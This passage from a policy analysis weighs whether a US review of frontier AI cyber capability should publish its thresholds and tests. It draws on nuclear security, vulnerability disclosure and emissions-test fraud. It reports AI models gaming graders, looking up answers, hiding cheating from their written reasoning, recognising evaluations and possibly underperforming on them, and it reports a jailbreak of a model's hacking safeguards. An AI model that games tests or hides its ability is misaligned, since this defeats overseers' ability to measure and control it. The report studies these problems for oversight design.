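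Several items that are harmless on their own might also help an attacker when combined. If officials announced that Kestrel had passed the threshold, that partners would have it for two months, and that the partners included rural hospitals, a thief could start looking for the least protected hospital. The first two facts are useful to other developers and customers, so the better remedy is to withhold the partners' identities while they have exclusive access. Officials could still publish the criteria for choosing partners, unless only a few organisations could meet them.

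### The attack that nuclear plants must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to describe the attacks that nuclear power plants must be able to defeat, while keeping back details that would help an attacker. It publishes a general description, called the "design basis threat", in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The regulation describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider and may carry automatic weapons and explosives. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. It does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. The NRC protects these details but shares them with plant operators, who need them to prepare.

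The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes the mock attacks the agency uses to test each plant every three years. Inspectors walk round the site, study the guards' positions and rehearse attacks on a mock-up of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with technical support from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carries these out with simulated weapons, while a separate shift of guards continues to protect the plant. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or drain coolant from the spent fuel pool.

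The report also publishes the marking scheme. An exercise is "effective" if the guards carry out their approved strategy effectively and "ineffective" if they do not. It is "marginal" if the guards prevent the loss of a whole target set but the attackers get part of it first, and "indeterminate" if something went wrong with the exercise itself. The detailed inspection procedure is not public, so an attacker can learn what counts as a failure but not how inspectors would try to cause one at a particular plant.

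In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. It carried out 162 security inspections in all, down from 180 in 2024 because of a lapse in government funding. Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) gives a figure of 184 for 2023. The 2025 inspections produced 64 findings, 48 per cent fewer than in 2024. The public cannot easily tell how much of this improvement is real, because the NRC also told inspectors in June 2025 to examine only the minimum required samples.

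The public report shows that 41 of the 61 findings at power plants concerned cybersecurity. Attackers can learn from this where plants most often fall short, but not which plants have problems or what those problems are. The NRC puts the details of each finding in a non-public enclosure, and says it withholds details of the more serious ones to keep them from possible adversaries.

Totals conceal less about each site when they cover only a few. The NRC names the only two American fuel facilities in its highest category, which handle highly enriched uranium, and reports that all three of their violations in 2025 concerned access control. A reader can infer that at least one of the two broke an access rule, although the NRC gave all three violations its lowest severity level. De Mooy's proposed annual statistics on AI reviews would have the same problem if only three or four developers submitted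 models.

The NRC reached this balance gradually. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took its website offline and put most of the material back in stages. In 2004 it stopped publishing the results of security inspections at individual plants, but later restored some of them in a reduced form. Its public summary now shows whether a plant has a security finding of very low significance or a more serious one, without separating the three more serious grades. Congress gets more information than the public does. In a letter of 16 June 2026, the NRC (2026) told its Senate oversight committee that the law requires an unclassified report each year and a classified one if needed.

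The 2025 report does not link any incident to information the NRC had published. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that a moderate increase in risk would probably not show up.

The nuclear rules support publishing the capability measured in an AI review more clearly than they support publishing the threshold. The NRC describes the kind of attack but hides its size. The hidden numbers mark the limit of a plant's required defences, so an attacker who knew how many intruders plants prepared for could bring more. Knowing the threshold for designating an AI model brings a criminal no closer to defeating a hospital's defences. A defender of confidentiality could fairly argue that the NSA should follow the NRC's example, but the reason for hiding the nuclear numbers applies to an AI threshold only if the threshold describes somebody's real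 defences, as in the four-hour example.

The comparison also fails because leaked test content is more dangerous in AI. An attack on a nuclear plant needs people, weapons and a journey to the site, so knowledge alone is of limited use, but anyone can copy an exploit and use it from another country. Plant operators and AI developers have different interests, too. The NRC wants operators to know the threat so that they will prepare for it, whereas a developer that knows a threshold might tune its model to stay below it.

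Nuclear threats also change slowly enough for the NRC to describe them in a regulation and inspect every three years. UK AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that trend held, the length would increase about 200 times in three years, so a description of AI capability would need revising far more often. It would also lose its value to adversaries sooner, because a level that only one American model could reach in spring might be within reach of a downloadable model the following year.

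### How the government decides which flaws to keep

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is closer in subject to an AI cyber review. When a US agency finds a software flaw unknown to the maker, officials use the VEP to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying and other operations. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts that the government created the process in 2010 but kept its existence classified until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Officials denied this and, to support their denial, revealed that they had a process that favoured disclosure.

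The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for the policy in May 2014 and sued in July, according to its page on the case. EFF says the government at first considered the process too secret to release "even a word". Officials later released a version with every reference to "offensive" use blacked out, and swore that acknowledging such use could cause "serious damage to the national security". They acknowledged it in January 2016, after EFF had collected extensive evidence that the information was already public. A federal judge allowed the remaining redactions that March. According to Courthouse News, these included the names of individuals and agencies in the document's headers, and the judge found that officials had not previously made the redacted passages public.

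Zero Day describes the timetable in the released policy. The secretariat had one business day to tell the participating agencies about a flaw, and the agencies had five days to say whether disclosing or keeping it would affect their work. If the decision was to disclose, the agency that found the flaw had seven business days to do so. The timetable doesn't identify any flaw or product. The policy does reveal some gaps, since it exempts flaws that agencies buy under a nondisclosure agreement or get from certain foreign governments. Knowing about these exemptions helps people judge the government's promises more than it helps an attacker.

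In November 2017 the White House published a revised charter, which The Washington Times (2017) called its first public explanation of how the government decides whether to disclose security flaws. Several of the questions it lists for officials concern defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether a patch is practical. Others concern the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and law enforcement, and the possible harm to relations with companies and foreign partners. Officials should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

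The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has since reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 29 as new submissions and ten as flaws from earlier years that officials had reconsidered. It does not state how many flaws makers later patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that number. It also omits how many flaws officials reviewed or kept. Zero Day adds that the law requires such figures from 2018 onwards, but that ODNI had released only those for 2023.

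An adversary could try to estimate how many flaws officials kept secret. Officials had earlier claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate held for new submissions in 2023, of which they disclosed 29, they kept about three. But this estimate leaves out exempt flaws and those kept from earlier years, and it would not help anyone find any of the flaws.

These accounts give no sign that publishing the policy, the charter or the count led to an attack. However, EFF and the journalists involved were not looking for one, and a foreign service that learned something useful would not announce it. The clearest known harm came from the tools themselves. Dark Reading (2017) recalls that the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret NSA attack tools the year before the charter, and The Washington Times links the loss of such tools to large-scale attacks in the United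 States and abroad. Those tools were the equivalent of test content, and they leaked even though they were classified.

This history is a reason to be cautious about the government's October claim that disclosing the voluntary framework could cause "grave damage". Officials made a similar prediction about the VEP and then released the information, and no one has reported any damage. The new claim could still be right. By 2016 the world already knew that the United States used software flaws for spying, so the admission added little, whereas nobody outside the process knows the NSA's threshold. The VEP's criteria are also questions for officials to weigh, with no score that triggers a decision, so they are a better precedent for publishing procedures and reasons than for publishing a number.

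The VEP also dates from a time when people found flaws slowly. RAND researchers found in 2017 that the flaws in one set available to the US government generally lasted seven years or more before someone disclosed them or the maker unwittingly removed them. AI has increased the scale of discovery, but the number of published flaws has not yet risen to match. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing produced more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had become published entries in the standard catalogue of flaws. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to how the government decides which ones to keep secret.

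Faster discovery also weakens the argument that secrecy gives the government a lasting lead. If Kestrel can find a flaw in a file-transfer program within a few days, a rival's model may find it soon after, and an adversary could have access to that model. Keeping the flaw secret for the full 30 days would then leave American users exposed for most of a month for an advantage that might last a week.

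## Whether publication lets developers and models game the tests

A test item may need to stay secret even if it would be useless to an attacker, because a model trained on it will score higher than its ability warrants and may be restricted by mistake. Publishing the threshold can lower scores if developers keep their models just below it or make them look weaker than they are, and a dangerous model may then avoid restriction.

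### Leaked items and inflated scores

Suppose Kestrel can solve 30 per cent of the tasks in a test by its own ability, and has also memorised the answers to a random 30 per cent of all the tasks. Some of the memorised tasks are ones it could have solved anyway, so its expected score is

0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.51.

If the threshold is 50 per cent, memorisation alone puts Kestrel above it. A model that can solve a share *c* of the tasks and has memorised a random share *m* should score *c* + *m*(1 − *c*). Kestrel would reach 50 per cent by memorising about 29 per cent of the tasks. A model that could already solve 45 per cent would need to memorise only 9 per cent, so even a small leak can change the decision on a model near the threshold.

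The calculation assumes that the memorised tasks are a random selection. Kestrel's score would stay at 30 per cent if it had memorised only tasks it could already solve, and would rise to 60 per cent if it had memorised only tasks beyond its ability. Evaluators rarely know which tasks a model has memorised, so they cannot simply subtract the effect.

An inflated score helps a company sell a coding assistant, but in a cyber review it makes the developer's model look more dangerous than it is. The developer therefore has good reason to keep test items out of its training data, but it may not succeed, because developers collect public text and code in bulk.

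The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests then check the model's own repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two separate reasons.

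One reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning gave, from memory, the approximate version of the software that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. OpenAI published examples of this but did not estimate how many points it had added to any model's score.

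The other reason was faulty tests. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required one way of writing the code, and others checked for features that were not in the description. The 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate of faults is probably lower in the rest of the set.

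Faulty tests lower scores, but contamination can help a model pass them. If a hidden test requires a function name that the task description omits, a model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering it. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass such tests. Keeping the tasks secret would have stopped models from memorising them but would not have fixed the tests, and the engineers could find the faults only because they could read the tasks.

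OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but has since audited that test too. The best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months. Much of the rise may be real progress, but a score on public tasks can't show whether it is.

Hacking tests provide similar evidence. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, cite earlier research in which agents solved 14.4 per cent of a reused set of capture-the-flag challenges but only 6.3 per cent of those in live competitions, though the live challenges may have been harder. In the same research, giving an agent web search raised its score from about 13 to 24 per cent, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

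Milner and colleagues examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges to see whether each model had carried out an attack before it found the flag. They found a real exploit behind only 62 to 87 per cent of the flags, depending on the set of challenges. Memorisation seems to explain little of the shortfall. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had recalled nine from training and worked out 115. In other cases, the model came across a flag in the target without demonstrating an exploit. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with an observed attack behind them, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 per cent, and the ranking changed. AI judges did most of the classifying, though security researchers who rechecked a sample usually agreed with them.

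### What a held-out test leaves open

In a held-out test, evaluators keep the items from developers and out of training data. AITE, the platform that NIST launched in July 2026, uses held-out tests. Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can see, developers supply models, and NIST tests the models in the order they arrive.

NIST publishes much of the information about its tests. For each one, NIST's *AITE Overview* gives a test plan, the number of trials and the scoring method. The test on controlling quantum devices, for instance, has 641 trials and uses the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between a model's answers and the correct ones. NIST also posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. The data and models themselves are protected as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that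 is sensitive but not classified, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

An agency can therefore explain its scoring while keeping the data hidden, but AITE is weaker evidence that this works for tests of hacking. Its three initial tests involve quantum devices, genomes and images of public emergencies, and it launched with results from a single model. NIST warns against generalising from so few tasks.

CAISSI has taken a similar approach in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions that the centre developed with Scale AI. Scale published overall results for about 30 models but says it withholds the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, improving at the test without improving at the subject. Scale has an interest in saying this because it sells evaluations, but the coding and hacking results also support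 the claim.

NIST gives one purpose of AITE as removing the potential for contamination, and elsewhere claims only to reduce the risk. The weaker claim is the safer one. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which a model can get an answer without the ability that a test is meant to measure:

- It trained on the item itself, in whatever wording.
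- It trained on the documents from which somebody wrote the item.
- It trained on later material that revealed the answer, such as news of an event it is supposed to predict.
- It trained on so many similar items that it can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning.
- It finds the answer while taking the test.

Keeping the test items private prevents only the first of these. Angulo and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields where test writers usually rely on public documents. If an evaluator builds a private task around a known flaw in a file-transfer program, Kestrel may already have read the report that explained the flaw.

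The NSA may have an advantage here because it could build tasks from unpublished flaws. Such a test would measure a model's ability to find new flaws much better than one built from old reports, but it would do far more harm if it leaked. The agency would also have to control where the model runs. If it tested Kestrel through a service on the developer's computers, one form of access that ExecutiveGov describes, the secret tasks would pass through those computers and might remain in their records.

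Reviewers can check whether a model relies on familiar patterns by changing details that should not matter. If Kestrel takes over a range but fails when reviewers rename the machines and move the files, its original score probably depended partly on familiar patterns. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes beforehand and reporting both scores. Few evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge such problems. Of 41 documents that the researchers chose to audit, 13 per cent reported how much computing or effort the evaluators had allowed the model, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. These figures are approximate because the people classifying the documents often disagreed.

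### When models cheat during a test

Models can also raise their scores by exploiting the way a test is run. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search of CAISI's records for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, models succeeded by looking up answers in at least 0.3 per cent of runs. On another test, which CAISI labels internal, they succeeded by gaming the grader in at least 4.8 per cent. Keeping that test in-house evidently did not close its loopholes. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that closing two loopholes in a public test of almost the same name lowered agents' success rates.

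AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five, from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning, so evaluators have to watch what a model does.

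Keeping scoring code secret might reduce grader gaming, but it can also lead a model to try to discover the code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' July attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer, not stealing the answers.

Cheating can change a result far more than most leaks would. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

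| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If reviewers restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under the usual method and above it under the other two. A developer therefore needs to know both the threshold and how reviewers treat cheating. Reviewers could publish their rule on cheating without revealing any tasks.

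The right way to score an unintended solution to a hacking test is not obvious. Suppose Kestrel reaches a protected database by a route that the range's designers had not noticed. A criminal could use the same route, so counting it as a failure would understate the danger. If Kestrel instead tampers with the scoring program, it has not shown that it can reach the database, so reviewers should not count the attempt as a takeover. They might still report it as a sign of how the model behaves when it has too much access.

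### Staying below a known threshold

A developer can respond to a published threshold by making a less capable model, which is often what the reviewers would want. It can instead keep the capability and prevent the test from showing it, which defeats the review. De Mooy's example of adding capability with extra computing power after the main training run falls somewhere between the two, because the model is below the threshold when reviewers apply the rule but may later exceed it.

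A developer that aims just below a threshold may still cross it by chance. Kestrel's reviewers designate any model that achieves at least three takeovers in ten attempts. If its developer reduced its true success rate to 25 per cent, just below that threshold, Kestrel would still have a 47 per cent chance of designation. The chance would be 32 per cent at a success rate of 20 per cent, and 7 per cent at a rate of about 10 per cent. To be fairly sure of avoiding designation, a developer would have to reduce the model's capability well below the published threshold.

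Repeated reviews would reverse this advantage. At its original rate of 40 per cent, Kestrel escapes about one review in six by luck. If its developer could submit it three times and keep the best result, the chance of escaping at least once would be 42 per cent. Reviewers can prevent this by combining the results of repeated tests on the same model, and announcing this practice would do no harm.

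Keeping the threshold secret might not stop a determined participant from finding it. The Order's framework lets developers ask whether a model still under development meets the designation. Suppose Kestrel's developer has seven successive versions, ranked by hacking ability on its own tests. If officials' answers were reliable, it could ask about the fourth version, then about the second or sixth depending on the answer, and after a third question it would know which version, if any, was the first to be covered. Officials could limit the number of requests, but participants would still learn more about a secret threshold than companies outside the process would.

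There seems to be no public case of an AI developer keeping a model just below a government's cyber threshold. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since such thresholds are new and the American one is secret. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has a different concern, that the most capable systems could escape review under the Order entirely. It proposes that developers disclose any system at or above the state of the art, whatever its stage of development. That would make it harder to avoid review through timing, whether or not officials published the threshold.

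A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that the model deliberately underperformed, and the cheating METR detected would have raised its score. But METR warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

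Keeping test items secret does not prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested, because it still receives the items during the test. A model whose training data included a published threshold might in principle be able to identify which results have consequences, but nobody seems to have shown that this changes its score.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen provides a proven case of cheating on a test of harmful emissions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. Laboratories ran this test on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The software detected it from signals such as steering wheel position and speed, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40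 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

The published emission limit gave Volkswagen a motive to cheat, but the fraud worked because the test procedure was predictable. If the EPA had kept the limit secret and run the same test, the software would still have recognised the test and turned on the emission controls. Honest manufacturers would not have known how clean their cars had to be.

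Regulators made the tests less predictable and left the limits public. A week after the accusation, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions they could reasonably expect in normal driving, without saying exactly what the tests would be. The European Union was already preparing road tests and required them for new types of car from September 2017. Its rules specify the permitted mix of urban, rural and motorway driving, among other conditions, but the route and the traffic vary. The basic limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car remained 80 milligrams per kilometre, although the road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much.

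This is good evidence that a public limit can work alongside a test that nobody can predict in detail. But while milligrams per kilometre mean the same on any road, a result such as "three takeovers in ten attempts" means little unless readers know which range was used. If reviewers changed the range for each AI model, they would have to show that the new one was about as hard as the old. CAISSI's method of placing tasks and models on a common scale could help if enough models had attempted both ranges.

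AI reviewers also have no real equivalent of testing a car on the open road, since they cannot let Kestrel attack a working hospital. They can vary their simulated networks and retest the model after its release, but a capable model might still detect that a network is artificial. A model might also learn to recognise tests without anyone at its developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test.

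### What must stay secret for the test to work

The table sets out which of these problems secrecy would prevent.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Would secret test content prevent it? | Would a secret threshold prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the items | Too high | Yes, while they stay secret | No |
| The model trained on public sources behind the items | Too high | Only if the sources are secret too | No |
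| The model finds answers during the test | Too high | Partly, but isolating the model matters more | No |
| The model games the grader | Too high, if undetected | Partly | No |
| The tests reject correct work | Too low | No, and outsiders cannot find the fault | No |
| The developer really limits the model's ability | Accurate | No | Partly, if the developer cannot infer the threshold |
| The model shows less ability under test | Too low | Partly, if the test is harder to recognise | Hardly, if it holds back in every test |

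The tasks, target systems, solutions and scoring code have to stay secret until reviewers retire them. The particular variations that reviewers plan for the next model also have to stay secret, because a predictable set of variations is little better than a fixed test.

The test still works if developers know the capability it measures, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and the rules on cheating and repeated submissions. They could use this information to prepare, but it would not give them the answers. Reviewers would need a way to prove that they had not altered a secret test to suit a particular model.

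Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide, and bank supervisors face a similar choice over their stress tests. Publishing it gives developers more reason to keep a model just below it, but reviewers can weaken that incentive by requiring a margin. They could announce, for example, that they will designate Kestrel unless the results make a true success rate of 30 per cent or more unlikely. A model with a true rate of exactly 30 per cent would fail all ten attempts only about 3 per cent of the time, but would succeed no more than once about 15 per cent of the time. If reviewers accepted a 5 per cent risk of missing such a model, Kestrel would avoid designation only by failing all ten attempts.

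That rule would often misclassify weaker models, since one with a true success rate of 10 per cent would succeed at least once in about two reviews out of three. More attempts would reduce these mistakes but require more computing and time. Neither a margin nor a secret threshold would catch a model that hides its ability completely.

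## What unpublished criteria cost developers

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it, but it also prevents an honest developer from planning. A review is predictable if a developer can work out in advance whether it will cover a model, how long it will take, what officials may do with the result and how to contest a mistake. Knowing whether a model will be covered is most useful before training, when the developer decides how much to spend, while the other information matters mainly before launch.

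Uncertainty about how long a review will take costs developers money even when the average review is no longer. If every review took exactly 30 days, Kestrel's developer could submit the model on 1 March and announce a launch on 31 March. Suppose half of all reviews take 10 days and half take 50, and the developer can't tell which Kestrel will get. The average is still 30 days, but a developer that must not miss its launch date has to allow 50. Half the time, the finished model will sit unused for 40 days.

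### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's most disruptive intervention so far came ten days after the Order. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

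Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

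A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) attributes the 90-minute deadline to the Commerce Department's directive, but on this timeline the deadline came with the earlier phone call.

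The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

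The department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown calls this use of the powers novel. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

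According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) criticizes the letter for giving no specific details. Both accounts can be right, since the letter could name a type of risk without giving the evidence for it.

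On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to reconsider "should circumstances change", as quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A developer cannot plan around a condition that broad. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported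 technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming requests more often, which inconveniences customers.

The two sides still disagree about much of this:

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic have a chance to act first? | They spent hours on Friday trying to get it to withdraw the model (Axios) | The government knew about the launch, did not object, and then gave 90 minutes' notice without details (Axios) | The NSA was seeking emergency controls before the launch, according to a *Washington Post* report (Herrera and Nolan) |
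| How serious was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities (Herrera and Nolan) | Much weaker models could do the same things (Anthropic) | A security executive who read Amazon's report thought the response out of proportion (Axios) |
| What prompted the letter? | An evaluation of the risks, not a phone call (S&P Global) | The government learned of Amazon's report (Anthropic) | Reporters trace it to Jassy's call (Herrera and Nolan) |

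David Sacks, a White House adviser, has said publicly that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Sacks's account does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detail, because officials could have demanded a fix without explaining the threat.

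Anthropic's best evidence concerns the one flaw for which Fable 5 wrote a working demonstration of an attack. The company says all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it had also given Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, the executive who defended the company. Officials have not published a competing test.

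Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, gave the government's fullest public defence at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and officials may have worried more about the underlying model than about this jailbreak. Without seeing the assessment, another developer cannot tell which of these concerns led to the shutdown.

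### Whether published criteria would have prevented it

Officials had not finished the secret framework, so it did not cause the suspension. The episode is evidence of what developers face when officials act without settled rules. Keeping settled rules secret would have some of the same effects, but a company shown them privately would at least know what to expect.

Publishing the threshold would probably have changed little. An administration official told Axios that anything at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic could have predicted that Mythos 5 met that standard, since its predecessor had set it. The company says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before the launch. It was unprepared for how officials would respond to a jailbreak found after release.

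A rule on jailbreaks would have been more useful. Officials might have said they would demand withdrawal only if a jailbreak gave users an ability that other available models lacked. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have stayed online if Anthropic's tests are right. Or officials might have said they would demand withdrawal after any jailbreak of a Mythos-level model. Anthropic already believed that no model could resist every jailbreak, so it could then have delayed the release or restricted it to known customers.

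Anthropic has since proposed criteria of this kind, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- For how many different hacking tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can somebody find out about it?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. Officials might have scored it differently, but both sides would have known what they disagreed about. Publishing the questions would also do little to help attackers, because they don't reveal any jailbreak. But a company proposed them, and a developer has reason to prefer criteria that tolerate small failures.

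Published rules for choosing partners might have helped earlier. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the longer list damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. If the rules had required approval for each addition, Anthropic would have known to ask first. But if the suspicion rested on secret intelligence, Anthropic could not have learned from published rules which company to avoid.

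Even good criteria would not have stopped Commerce from using its separate export powers. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the Order's voluntary route. So a developer has to predict both the outcome of the review and whether another department will intervene anyway.

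Commerce could make its powers more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials identify the technical features that worry them, they could publish a control in an existing holding category for newly controlled items. Developers would know which thresholds concern the government. Officials would give up some flexibility, but they could keep an emergency power and promise written reasons within a few days of using it.

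Published criteria probably would not have prevented a confrontation, since the NSA wanted controls before anyone reported the jailbreak, but they might have made it shorter or narrower. OpenAI's experience two weeks later was calmer, and it could at least see from Anthropic's case what officials might do. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still said publicly that this was not quite the process the company thought optimal.

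### Large, small and open-weight developers

Critics of the secret framework say it favours large companies. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* argues that companies that know the terms can build for them, while others have to guess. Protect Democracy lists others who may lose out, including new entrants and independent open-source developers with no apparent way to become trusted partners.

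The known guest list for the August briefing fits this complaint. Reuters' sources named five large companies, and Forlini reports that Microsoft also reviewed the framework that day. Gold reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. The exclusion may not have been complete, since a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In May, officials had also briefed the start-up Reflection AI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). But that briefing was about the planned Order, so Reflection would not have learned from it what the finished framework required.

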